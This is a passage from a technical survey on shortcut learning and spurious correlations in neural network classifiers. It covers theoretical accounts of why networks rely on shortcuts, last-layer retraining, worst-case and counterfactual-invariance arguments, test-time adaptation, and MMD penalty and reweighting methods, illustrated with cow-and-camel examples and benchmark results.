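where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and the stable feature, and α is the share of typical examples. The factor 2α − 1 is the same one that governs the first step in the four-point task. In Waterbirds, α is about 0.95, so the background dominates at first unless the bird is at least 90% as strong a feature. If only 60% of the pictures were typical, the background would have to be more than five times as strong as the bird.

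Puli and colleagues object to the simplicity account because learning a shortcut first does not explain why a network keeps using it. They also note that simplicity, in the usual sense of linear versus nonlinear features, cannot explain their own experiment, where both features are linear. But the experiment still makes the shortcut faster to learn, because the researchers multiplied it by 10, a factor they chose to mirror findings that networks learn shortcuts first.

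*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how learning a shortcut early can block later learning. Every input in the task is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR), so neither input predicts the label alone. The third input is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction r of the examples. The network has one hidden layer of neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and pass it on if it is positive.

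At first, the weights for both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single input already predicts the label. Once the network is confident about the typical examples, which make up most of the data, they change the weights very little, so the weights for XOR almost stop growing. The paper proves that if exceptions are rare enough, a network trained for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut gets nearly all typical examples right and nearly all exceptions wrong.

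With more exceptions, their simulations had a different outcome. The shortcut's weights grew, then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR later. In a simplified model with one neuron, the margin that the shortcut gives to typical examples settles at log((1 − r)/r), which is also the best predictor's log-odds given the shortcut alone. The stable feature then grows at the rate

2r(1 − r) · log((1 − r)/r)

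If the stable feature starts with a weight of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 13 units of time when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 59 units when 1% are, and 404 units when 0.1% are.

*Complexity Matters* likewise reports that networks learned the stable feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. In its experiments, the label was the product of several inputs, each +1 or −1, and the shortcut was the product of a smaller number of other inputs. Shortcuts nearly as complex as the stable feature also slowed learning. But the networks, which received new examples throughout training, eventually fitted the stable feature perfectly, even when the correlation strength was 0.99.

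A network trained on unlimited new data can't lower its loss by memorising exceptions to the shortcut, because it never sees the same one twice. Ordinary training repeats examples, so a network can memorise the exceptions and have little loss left to reduce by learning shape. A delay in learning shape can then plausibly become permanent. *Complexity Matters* found that slower learning of the stable feature was associated with worse performance when data were limited.

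### Telling the accounts apart

The explanations can all be true of the same network, but they differ about what should happen when conditions change.

| Account | With longer training on the same data | What should reduce reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical skew | Reliance falls very slowly | Equal numbers of typical examples and exceptions, even if some are copies |
| Geometric skew and memorised noise | Reliance remains | More distinct exceptions, less noise, or a loss that limits margins |
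| Simplicity bias | Reliance can fall once the network learns the stable feature | A shortcut that is harder to learn, or a stable feature that is easier |

Li and colleagues trained networks on a version of Coloured MNIST, and the networks learned colour quickly and the digit only later. When the researchers added random noise to the images, the networks relied more on colour, although the noise contained no information about the label. Memorising the noise would make a network rely more on colour, but the noise may also have made the digits harder to read, which would fit the simplicity account just as well.

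The training method also affects how much a network relies on a shortcut. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, with Adam, a common variant that rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the weight on a weakly useful input can therefore change about as fast as the weight on a strongly useful one. In the paper's theoretical example, plain gradient descent ends up using one of two informative inputs, while a simplified version of Adam uses both. On Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MNLI, networks trained with Adam had better worst-group accuracy than those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

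Networks trained with Adam still use the shortcut. Puli and colleagues used Adam for their benchmark networks, and those trained with the ordinary loss had worst-group accuracy between 60% and 73%.

They also found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 percentage points with the step size (the learning rate) and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Large values of both gave the best result. They attribute this to large steps, which make training unstable and stop the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a different explanation, based on individual neurons in a network trained on coloured digits. As a neuron came to rely more on the shortcut, a single large update could reset it, presumably after the network had misclassified some exceptions. Li and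 colleagues found that smaller batches, which make the steps more random, also reduced reliance on colour.

These results make it hard to attribute shortcut use to the data alone. It is still unclear which mechanism matters most in large networks, because learning rate, batch size and optimiser change both the order in which a network learns features and its final margins.

### Features that networks learn but under-use

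A network that misclassifies cows on sand may never have learned to recognise a cow's shape, or it may have learned to but given shape too little weight. Researchers can often tell which by refitting only the last layer on a small data set without the spurious correlation. This changes the weight given to each feature but leaves the earlier layers, which compute the features, unchanged. If accuracy on exceptions such as cows on sand recovers, the earlier layers already encoded the stable feature, in this case the cow's shape.

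*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared networks trained on the usual Waterbirds images with networks trained on images of the birds alone. Both classified birds without a background about equally well, so the first networks had learned the features of birds almost as well as the second, even though they used backgrounds to make predictions. Refitting their last layer greatly improved their accuracy on the worst group. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so some of what they had learned about birds may have come from there.

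*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extended the comparison to a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group. This method clearly outperformed ordinary training, but networks trained either way performed similarly after their last layers were refitted. Most of the difference therefore came from how the last layer used the features.

*Complexity Matters* helps to explain why refitting works. In its experiments, some neurons learned the stable feature and others learned the shortcut, and the shortcut neurons kept it even after the network had learned the task. Refitting mainly lowered the last layer's weights on those neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same division in their simulations when there were enough exceptions. When exceptions were extremely rare, the network hardly learned XOR at all, so refitting would have recovered little.

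Ordinary training can even make the stable feature harder to recover. *Freeze then Train* refitted the last layer before and after ordinary training, on images that combined a simple shortcut with a more complex stable feature. Training improved the refitted layer's accuracy when the stable feature was less noisy than the shortcut, and reduced it when the stable feature was noisier. A perfect stable feature has no noise, so it falls in the first case, but a medical image may not contain one.

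Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the resulting classifiers remain susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining the last layer only changes the weights of the features that the earlier layers supply. If a feature responds to both the disease and the shortcut, the last layer cannot use the feature to detect the disease without also responding to the shortcut, unless another feature cancels the shortcut's effect.

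## Which features a classifier should rely on

A classifier that relies on the background does badly on the coast but well wherever cows still stand on grass. Whether it should ignore the background depends on where people will use it. The argument for relying on stable features only has five premises:

1. The causal graph holds. Shape and background are independent given the label, the label affects the photograph only through the shape, and the classifier can recover the shape from the photograph.
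2. Only P(Z | Y), the share of each animal on each background, changes between settings.
3. The proportions of cows and camels stay the same.
4. The shift family contains the uncorrelated distribution, in which animal and background are independent.
5. The aim is the lowest expected loss in the worst case, for a predictor that stays the same in every setting.

If all five hold, no predictor has a lower worst-case loss than the best predictor that uses shape alone.

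### The worst-case argument

Let R(f, P) be the expected loss, or risk, of a predictor f on a distribution P, and let P° be the uncorrelated distribution. Let f* be the predictor that returns P(Y = 1 | C), the probability of a cow given the shape.

On P°, the background provides no evidence about the animal, so no predictor has a lower risk there than f*. Since f* uses only the shape, its risk depends only on P(Y) · P(C | Y), which is the same for every member of the family. Its risk is therefore the same everywhere. For any other predictor f,

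max over P of R(f, P) ≥ R(f, P°) ≥ R(f*, P°) = max over P of R(f*, P)

In the earlier example, shape is right 80% of the time and the background is right 90% of the time in training. f* has a loss of 0.50 in every setting, while the predictor that ordinary training approaches has a loss of 0.88 on P°. The argument works even if the correlation can only disappear, not reverse.

With the logistic loss, only f* has the lowest worst-case loss, because any predictor that gives different probabilities has a higher loss on P°. With accuracy, other predictors can tie with f*. For example, if shape is right 95% of the time, a predictor that gives the background its training weight still follows the shape whenever the two conflict, so its worst-case accuracy equals that of f*.

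Makar and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that f* is the best predictor on P° and the best risk-invariant predictor, which is one that has the same risk on every member of the family. The inequalities above extend the comparison to predictors whose risk varies. These may do better than f* in some settings, but their worst-case risk is at least as high as that of f*.

Risk invariance is useful even to someone who doesn't care about the worst case. If a predictor's risk is invariant, testing it on held-out photographs from the training collection also estimates its loss on the coast. The same test can't estimate that loss for a predictor that uses the background.

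To see which predictors are risk-invariant, let r(y, z) be a predictor's average loss on photographs with label y and background z. Makar and colleagues use the fact that the risk is a weighted average of these losses:

R(f, P) = Σ over y of P(y) · Σ over z of P(z | y) · r(y, z)

Only the weights P(z | y) change between settings. If they can take any values, the risk is invariant exactly when the average loss for each animal is the same on grass and on sand.

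A predictor can satisfy this condition and still use the background. Suppose the animal's outline and its ears each identify it correctly 80% of the time, on either background. A predictor that follows the outline on grass and the ears on sand is right 80% of the time in every setting, but changing the background can change its answer. Counterfactual invariance rules out this predictor because it requires the same answer for the same animal on both backgrounds.

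Veitch and colleagues prove a related result in their Theorem 4.2. Among counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk in any setting that differs from training only in selection or in a common cause of label and shortcut. For cows and camels, this follows from Bayes' rule, because P(Y | C) depends only on P(Y) and P(C | Y), and neither changes.

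If the text causes the label, as with votes on whether a review is helpful, the theorem needs further conditions. The correlation must be purely spurious, whether it comes from selection or a common cause. If it comes from a common cause, the stable features and the common cause must also have separate, additive effects on the label. Otherwise the stable features could relate to the label differently in each setting.

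Theorem 4.2 compares counterfactually invariant predictors only with each other. Theorem 4.4 compares them with all predictors and shows that the best invariant one does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. It does if the correlation is purely spurious and every shortcut value in the data appears with more than one label.

The paper's counterexample is a feature that equals 1 only when label and shortcut both equal 1. Suppose a classifier's only input is whether an animal is grazing, and that cows graze whenever they are on grass, while camels never do. Moving a cow to sand would stop it grazing, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to ignore the feature and give every animal a 50% probability of being a cow. A predictor that classifies grazing animals as cows and gives the rest a 50% probability does better in every setting with some cows on grass.

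Premise 1 fails here because grazing depends on both the animal and the background. The advantage of using grazing as a feature shrinks as cows on grass become rarer, so using it lowers the worst-case loss only if the share of cows on grass has a lower limit. If at least 20% of the cows are on grass and half the animals are cows, the loss is at most 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62, compared with 0.69 for the invariant predictor.

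### When the correlation has known limits

The fourth premise fails if the correlation can vary but cannot disappear. Suppose the rate at which the background matches the animal can vary only from 85% to 95%, and is the same for cows and camels. A predictor that follows the background is then right at least 85% of the time, compared with 80% for one that uses shape.

The table gives the mean loss of four predictors. Three of them use both features, each with a different assumed reliability for the background.

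| Predictor | Background matches 10% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both, assuming 70% | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Both, assuming 85% | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Both, assuming 90% | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

If the background's reliability ranges from 85% to 95%, the predictor that assumes 85% has the lowest worst-case loss, 0.32. The proof is the same as before, with the 85% distribution in place of P°. No other predictor has a lower loss at 85%, and this predictor's loss falls as the background becomes more reliable.

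If the background matches at least 70% of the time, a predictor built for a 70% match rate has a loss of at most 0.45, so in every permitted setting it has a lower loss than a predictor that uses shape alone. It gives shape more weight than background, so it predicts the label shape indicates whenever the two disagree, and it is still right 80% of the time. Its loss is lower only because it is more confident when the features agree and less confident when they disagree.

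These results require knowing the limit, which a survey of where farmers keep their animals might provide but a single training set cannot. If the 70% limit is wrong and the classifier is used on the coast, its loss there is 0.78. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* mentions earlier methods that seek a compromise between stability and predictive power, including one with an adjustable probability that the predictor will generalise.

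The fifth premise is a choice of goal. If a share s of the photographs comes from the coast and the rest resemble the training set, the predictor with the training weights has an average loss of about 0.25 + 1.26 · s, which stays below 0.50 until s reaches about 20%. Someone sorting holiday pictures may reasonably accept occasional bad results on coastal photographs. Judging a classifier by its average loss is harder to defend if the errors all fall on the patients of one hospital, who gain nothing from its accuracy elsewhere.

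### When part of the correlation is real

An editor's preference for typical scenes can exaggerate a correlation that also exists outside the collection. In an earlier example, 70% of the cows lived on grass and 70% of the camels on sand, but the editor's selection raised both figures to 87.5% in the collection. If people use the classifier on all photographs from the same country, the background will match the animal 70% of the time.

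Suppose again that the outline is perfectly clear in 60% of the photographs and useless in the rest, so that a predictor using only shape is right 80% of the time. A predictor that also uses the background for the unclear cases is right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time. Discarding the background to remove the sampling bias lowers accuracy by eight percentage points.

Leaving the background's weight unchanged is also wrong, because a predictor trained on the biased sample would assign 87.5% confidence to its predictions for photographs with unclear outlines, but only 70% of those predictions would be correct. If the editor kept typical scenes three times as often as others, subtracting log 3 = 1.10 from the background's weight corrects this. The weight falls from log 7 = 1.95 to 0.85, the correct value for a background that matches 70% of the time. This removes only the part of the weight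 that selection added, but it requires knowing the selection probabilities.

Veitch and colleagues found a drawback of invariance in tests on product reviews. They trained classifiers to depend less on a review's sentiment and varied the correlation between sentiment and label in the test data. These classifiers did better than ordinary ones when the correlation differed from that in training, and somewhat worse when it was the same.

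### When class frequencies change

The third premise is often the least realistic. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) point out in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* that heart disease is more common in older populations, so P(Y) will be different when a model is used on an older population.

Even a predictor that uses only stable features needs a correction from Bayes' rule when class proportions change. If the share of cows falls from 50% to 10%, the correction subtracts 2.20 from the log-odds of a cow. If shape indicates the correct class 80% of the time, the log-odds of a cow given a cow-like outline drop from 1.39 to −0.81, and the probability drops from 80% to 31%. The correction lowers the mean loss from 0.50 to 0.25.

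The correction also raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, but only because the corrected predictor labels every animal a camel. Someone searching for the few cows would have to use its probabilities instead of its labels, for example by checking every animal with at least a 20% chance of being a cow.

The new class proportions can sometimes be estimated without labels. If cows are a share q of the animals, the share with a cow-like outline is 0.8 · q + 0.2 · (1 − q). If 26% of the new photographs show this outline, then q = 10%. The estimate relies on P(C | Y) staying the same, so a new breed of cow would distort it.

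Class proportions can also affect the risk of a predictor that ignores the shortcut. If a classifier that uses only shape correctly identifies 95% of camels and 65% of cows, its accuracy rises from 80% to 92% when the share of cows falls from 50% to 10%. Veitch and colleagues hold P(Y) fixed to exclude such changes, which are unrelated to spurious correlation.

Invariance may still help when the proportions vary. Jiang and Veitch used VLCS, a set of four photo collections with different class proportions, training on three collections and testing on the fourth. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised accuracy by 2.4 and 1.5 percentage points on two collections and made almost no difference on the other two.

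### When the covariate causes the label

A covariate is an additional variable recorded for each case, such as a patient's age. Blaas and colleagues consider covariates that cause the label. Their motivating example is body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. A high index can lead to thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, and both the weight and the thickening affect an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

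Let A be the covariate, Y the disease and X the ECG. Arrows run from A to Y, from A to X and from Y to X. Blaas and colleagues allow the mix of patients, P(A), to change and hold P(Y | A) and P(X | Y, A) fixed. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, A) ∝ P(X | Y, A) · P(Y | A)

Neither factor on the right changes, so a predictor that uses both the ECG, X, and the covariate, A, remains correct. P(Y | X) generally changes, because it averages over the patients' values of A.

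Suppose a disease affects 10% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and a test is right 80% of the time in both groups. A positive result implies a 31% chance of disease for a younger patient and a 73% chance for an older one, whatever the mix of ages. If the patient's age is unknown, a positive result implies a 46% chance in a population where a quarter of the patients are older, and 66% where three-quarters are. A predictor that learned 46% in the first population would be wrong in the second.

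Blaas and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which a high value of a biological marker indicated disease in patients without the covariate and health in patients with it. In the training population, 40% of patients had the covariate. A predictor that used only the marker did worse than guessing when that share rose above 80%. A predictor that used both the marker and the covariate did as well as the best possible predictor at every share. The method of Makar and colleagues, which makes predictions less dependent on the covariate, generally wasn't robust in this case.

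In a second simulation, the disease affected the marker much more strongly than the covariate affected the disease, and all the predictors performed almost equally well. In a third, the correlation between the covariate and the disease was spurious and varied. Neither predictor was robust, and including the covariate could make the results worse. The invariant method was slightly more robust than the predictor that used only the marker.

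The researchers then tested the theory on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. They trained networks to detect four kinds of abnormality, with and without the patient's age as an input. In the test data, they increased the share of recordings that came from patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%, and checked that each abnormality stayed about as common within each age group as before.

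Both kinds of network did worse on older patients in most categories. Adding age helped slightly but inconsistently with some abnormalities, particularly heart attacks and conduction disturbances, and it did not lower the ranking scores. The networks could not fully infer age from the ECG, since a model trained to do so explained at most 64% of the variance in age. Blaas and colleagues suggest that the disease may affect the ECG much more than age affects the disease, or that the networks did not learn to use age properly. The results are consistent with the prediction that including age does no harm, but they provide little evidence that leaving it out causes serious failures in practice.

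Adding a covariate A is safe only if P(Y | A) also holds outside the sample, and selection can change it. In a chest X-ray experiment, Makar and colleagues removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. A classifier given the patient's sex would learn these percentages, which don't hold for the patients the sample was drawn from. Whether age or sex is a useful input or a shortcut therefore depends on the data set.

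### Relearning the shortcut in each setting

The worst-case argument applies to predictors that stay the same in every setting. A predictor that can learn how the background relates to the animal in a new setting can still make use of the background. On the coast, where the background matches the animal 10% of the time, grass is strong evidence for a camel. Combining this evidence with shape gives 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.25, compared with 80% and 0.50 for shape alone. With the correct weights, using both features is never worse than using shape alone.

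Jiang and Veitch add a correction for each setting e to a predictor g that is meant to stay the same:

log-odds in setting e = g(X) + Mᵉ · h(X)

h(X) represents the changeable features, and Mᵉ is the weights, which the method can estimate from a few labelled examples. The method requires training data from several settings, but the shortcut feature does not have to be identified in advance. It searches for a g that predicts well in every setting and an h that improves the prediction when its weights can vary. It also encourages g(X) and h(X) to be independent given the label, as the graph implies. This independence does not guarantee that the method separates the features correctly.

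The number of labelled examples needed to find the direction of a correlation depends on how strong it is. If the background matches the animal 10% of the time, ten labelled photographs will almost certainly show that the relation has reversed. If it matches 60% of the time, ten photographs will show the wrong direction about one time in six, but the background is also less informative in that case, so giving it a small weight loses little accuracy.

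*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes a method that needs no labels from the new setting. It uses the stable predictor to estimate how the unstable feature relates to the label there. Take the coast again, where half the animals are cows and 10% of the animals on grass are cows:

1. The method gives each photograph a provisional label at random, using the stable predictor's probabilities. A cow-like outline receives the label "cow" with probability 80%, and a camel-like outline with probability 20%.
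2. It estimates how often these labels are right. For both animals, the answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. It can calculate this without true labels because the stable predictor is calibrated.
3. It counts the provisional cows on grass. Their share is 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 35.6%.
4. It corrects for the errors in the provisional labels.

The last step uses the formula

P(Y=1 | z) = [P(Ŷ=1 | z) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

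where Ŷ is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are its accuracies for camels and cows. The result is (0.356 + 0.68 − 1) / 0.36 = 10%, the true share of cows among the animals on grass. The method then adds the evidence from the two features, taking care to count the class proportions only once.

The paper proves that with enough unlabelled data this procedure approaches the best predictor for the new setting, under three conditions. P(Y | C) must be the same as in training, stable and unstable features must be independent given the label, and the stable feature must be informative in the new setting. The stable feature doesn't have to be very accurate, but a weaker one requires more unlabelled data. The procedure also assumes that the unstable classifier learns to predict the provisional labels correctly.

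The table shows accuracy in test environments where the shortcut had reversed. The synthetic data consist of the two noisy copies of the label described earlier, and the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time.

| Method | Synthetic data | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 28% |
| Jiang and Veitch, before adaptation | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| Jiang and Veitch, ten labelled examples | 89.3% | 85.3% |
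| *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, before adaptation | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, unlabelled examples | 89.2% | 88.1% |

Both methods come close to the 90% that correct use of the shortcut allows. These data sets suit the methods well because each data set has one clear shortcut that satisfies the independence condition.

The gains were smaller on PACS, a collection of objects in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Adaptation without labels raised accuracy by two to three percentage points on each style. Jiang and Veitch's stable predictor did better than ordinary training when tested on photographs, art paintings and cartoons, but it scored 62.1% on sketches, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training. They suspect that the three training styles, all in colour,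 were not diverse enough to prepare it for colourless sketches.

The two papers disagree about Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals for detecting tumours. Jiang and Veitch report that their stable predictor was 77.7% accurate at a new hospital, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* found that all the methods performed similarly when properly tuned, so part of that difference may come from tuning.

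Errors in the stable predictor also affect the adaptation. Suppose fog on the coast reduces the accuracy of shape from 80% to 70%, but the method still assumes 80%. It then estimates that 23% of the animals on grass are cows, when the true share is 10%. The method correctly infers that cows are a minority on grass, but it gives the background too little weight. If the overall share of cows changes instead, P(Y | C) also changes, and the stable predictor needs the correction for class frequencies before the adaptation.

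A violation of independence can be harder to notice. If tall grass hides the animals' legs and makes cows look more like camels, the method will underestimate the share of cows on grass. But independence may not be necessary. On synthetic data that violated it, adaptation without labels still raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%, while Jiang and Veitch's stable predictor scored 43.5%. The researchers suggest that the violation may have been weak in the test environment, or that a weaker condition is enough.

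Adaptation also requires a batch of cases from one setting. If photographs arrive one at a time from unknown places, the method cannot learn how the background relates to the label in each place, and the worst-case argument for relying on shape alone applies again.

### Comparison with predicting from causes only

The recommendation to use only the causal parents of the label comes from the same kind of worst-case argument, applied to the larger family of shifts that arbitrary interventions create. That family includes a distribution in which neither shape nor background is associated with the animal. If half the animals are cows, the best predictor for that distribution gives every photograph a 50% probability of showing a cow, and its loss is 0.69 on that distribution and every other in the family. Any predictor that uses shape does worse on that distribution, so its worst-case loss is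 higher.

For anticausal problems, the choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether the link from the label to the stable features can fail. If only the background's association with the animal changes, ignoring shape provides no protection and raises the worst-case loss from 0.50 to 0.69.

The approaches also need different data. Veitch and colleagues note that researchers studying causal parents usually start with a mixture of causes and effects, without knowing which is which, and look for relations that hold across environments. The approach of Veitch and colleagues can use data from a single environment, but someone has to identify the shortcut and record it for each case.

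In many medical problems, some features are causes of the label and others are effects. In the invented example of younger and older patients, age affects the risk of disease, and the disease affects the test result. If a quarter of the patients are older, the mean loss is 0.41 for a predictor that uses only age and 0.31 for one that also uses the test result. Ignoring the test result would make sense if it might stop reflecting the disease, for example because another hospital uses a faulty machine. If only the mix of ages changes, the test result remains as informative as before within each age group.

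## Methods that use the graph to remove a shortcut

A classifier is counterfactually invariant if its prediction stays the same when the background changes and the animal does not. Ordinary data cannot show whether a classifier is invariant, because each photograph has only one background. But the causal graph implies independence conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy, and researchers can test these in any data set that records the shortcut. Veitch and colleagues derived such conditions in 2021 and built a training method on them. Later methods reweight the sample, handle several shortcuts at once, or correct the predictions of a model that is already trained.

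### Independence conditions from the graph

A counterfactually invariant predictor f(X) uses only the part of the input that the shortcut does not affect, which in the photographs is the animal's shape. If shape and background are independent, either outright or given the label, then the predictions and the background must be too. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues covers three cases:

| Causal structure | Condition on an invariant predictor |
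|---|---|
| The label causes the features | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |
| The features cause the label, and a common cause links label and shortcut | f(X) is independent of Z outright |
| The features cause the label, selection links label and shortcut, and the correlation is purely spurious | f(X) is independent of Z given Y |

In the first case, the path from shape to background runs through the label, so conditioning on the label blocks it. In the second, the label is an effect of both the stable features and the common cause, so conditioning on it would open a path that is otherwise blocked. In the third, the sample is already conditioned on selection, a common effect of the label and the shortcut, which opens a path that conditioning on the label blocks.

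The two conditions usually conflict. In the earlier example, the background matches the animal in 90% of photographs, and the shape matches it in 80%. A rule that uses only shape labels 80% of cows and 20% of camels "cow" on either background, so its labels are independent of the background given the true label. But it labels 74% of the photographs with grass "cow" and 26% of those with sand, because most of the animals on grass are cows. A classifier that had to label the same share of photographs "cow" on each background would mislabel at least 40% of all photographs, even if it could recognise every animal.

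Fairness researchers use the same conditions when Z is an attribute such as sex. They call independence given the label equalised odds, and unconditional independence demographic parity. Veitch and colleagues point out that a predictor unaffected by a person's sex will satisfy one or the other depending on the causal structure. They leave open whether choosing between the two on this basis is ethically sound.

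The conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, for two reasons. First, they apply to whole groups, whereas invariance applies to each case. The earlier predictor that uses the outline on grass and the ears on sand is right equally often on both backgrounds, so it passes the test, but moving a cow from grass to sand can still change its prediction. Second, the data may lack some values of the shortcut, or the graph may omit a common cause of the shortcut and the input. A classifier that passes the test on grass and sand might still fail on snow. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a fundamental limit of data without interventions.

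### Adding a penalty to the loss

To enforce a condition during training, Veitch and colleagues minimise

average loss + λ · penalty

The penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of the shortcut, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The marginal penalty compares all the predictions on grass with all those on sand. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for cows and for camels and adds the results.

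Both use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between the averages of two sets that any function from a chosen class can produce. Comparing the predictions' own averages would not be enough. If every prediction on grass were 50%, and half of those on sand were 10% and half 90%, the averages would be equal but the distributions would not. For a common choice of functions, the squared MMD depends only on pairs of predictions:

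MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The similarity of two predictions is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. With unlimited data, the result is 0 only if the two distributions are the same.

This method requires a record of the shortcut, or of a stand-in for it, for every training case, but not for the cases the classifier later labels. Training data from one environment is enough. Choosing the penalty also requires knowing the causal direction and, for causal prediction, whether the correlation comes from a common cause or from selection.

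### What happens with the wrong penalty

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In the first experiment, the label was whether the review had a high star rating, so the label caused the text. They attached one of two suffixes to common words such as "the", and sampled the reviews so that the suffix matched the label 30% of the time. Then they swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. With the conditional penalty, which fits this graph, the rate fell to 1.4%. The best rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. Marginal penalties strong enough to stabilise the predictions also made them much less accurate.

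Two further experiments treated sentiment as the shortcut and used the star rating as a proxy for it. One classifier predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing", an anticausal task because the kind of product affects what people write. The other predicted whether readers had found the review helpful, which is a causal task. The researchers measured how much each classifier depended on sentiment by swapping positive and negative adjectives in the text. The penalty that matched the causal structure reduced the effect of the swap in both tasks. The marginal penalty made the product classifier more sensitive to the swap than it was without a penalty.

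In the helpfulness task, sentiment matched the label 30% of the time in training. A classifier without a penalty did worse than chance when sentiment matched the label 80% of the time in the test. The marginal penalty, which fits this task, did better under such shifts.

The researchers created the correlation in this task by requiring different numbers of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews. This amounts to an arrow from sentiment to the label, not a natural common cause. The marginal condition also follows from that graph, since the label is still a common effect. The experiment therefore supports the choice of penalty but does not test it under real confounding.

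The researchers also trained classifiers on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words predict the label "contradiction". The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave the same answer for every pair. Such a classifier satisfies every independence condition, but its accuracy is zero on some combinations of label and negation.

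The penalties can also remove harmless information. Suppose one region has both greener ground and a stockier breed of cow. Build and background are then associated among cows, although neither affects the other, so the conditional penalty would discourage a classifier from using build. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too conservative in such cases.

### Weighting the sample

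Makar and colleagues change how much each training case counts. A case with label y and shortcut z gets the weight

u(y, z) = P(y) · P(z) / P(y, z)

where all three probabilities come from the training data. Multiplying each group's share by its weight turns P(y, z) into P(y) · P(z). The weighted sample therefore represents the uncorrelated distribution, on which the best predictor uses shape alone.

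In the sample with 90% of the animals on their usual background, cows on grass make up 45% of the photographs and get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56. Cows on sand make up 5% and get a weight of 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. Likewise, camels on sand get a weight of 0.56 and camels on grass get 5, so each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the weighted total.

Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

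n_eff = (Σ u)² / Σ u²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. Here it is 36% of the actual number, so 10,000 photographs are worth about 3,600. If both classes and both backgrounds are equally common and a share p of the cases is typical, the effective share is 4p(1 − p). It falls to 19% at p = 0.95 and to 4% at p = 0.99. In the standard Waterbirds training set, each of the 56 waterbirds on land would get a weight of 14.7, and the 4,795 images would be worth about 1,190.

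If all the cows were on grass and all the camels on sand, P(y, z) would be zero for the other two groups and the formula would fail. No weight can make up for having no cows on sand. Makar and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that every label occurs with every value of the shortcut in training.

With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough. In a finite sample, a few heavily weighted photographs have a large influence on the result, so Makar and colleagues add a marginal MMD penalty on the network's internal representation of the photograph, using the same weights. The marginal penalty is correct here because shape and background are marginally independent in the weighted sample. Without the weights, it would force the classifier to make the errors that made the marginal condition unsuitable for cows and camels.

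They prove that this penalty does not exclude the best risk-invariant predictor, and they calculate how much it helps a linear classifier. Let Δ be the difference between the average inputs with one background and with the other, and suppose the penalty keeps the MMD below τ. The classifier's weight in the direction of Δ is then at most τ/‖Δ‖. This limits the classifier's capacity to fit random labels, and so to overfit. If the classifier's weights have a size of at most A, upper bounds on this capacity are

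- without the penalty: A · √(B_C² + B_Z²) / √n
- with the penalty: (A · B_C + τ · B_Z/‖Δ‖) / √n

B_Z is the largest size of an input along Δ, and B_C is the largest size of an input in the other directions. If B_Z is twice B_C and τ is close to zero, the penalty lowers the bound by a factor of √5, as much as five times as many photographs would. These are only upper bounds, but they suggest the penalty helps most when the shortcut accounts for much of the input, as a background often does.

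A network may satisfy an MMD penalty on the training data but not on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore discard every network whose MMD on held-out data differs significantly from zero, and choose the best performer among the rest.

### Results on birds and chest X-rays

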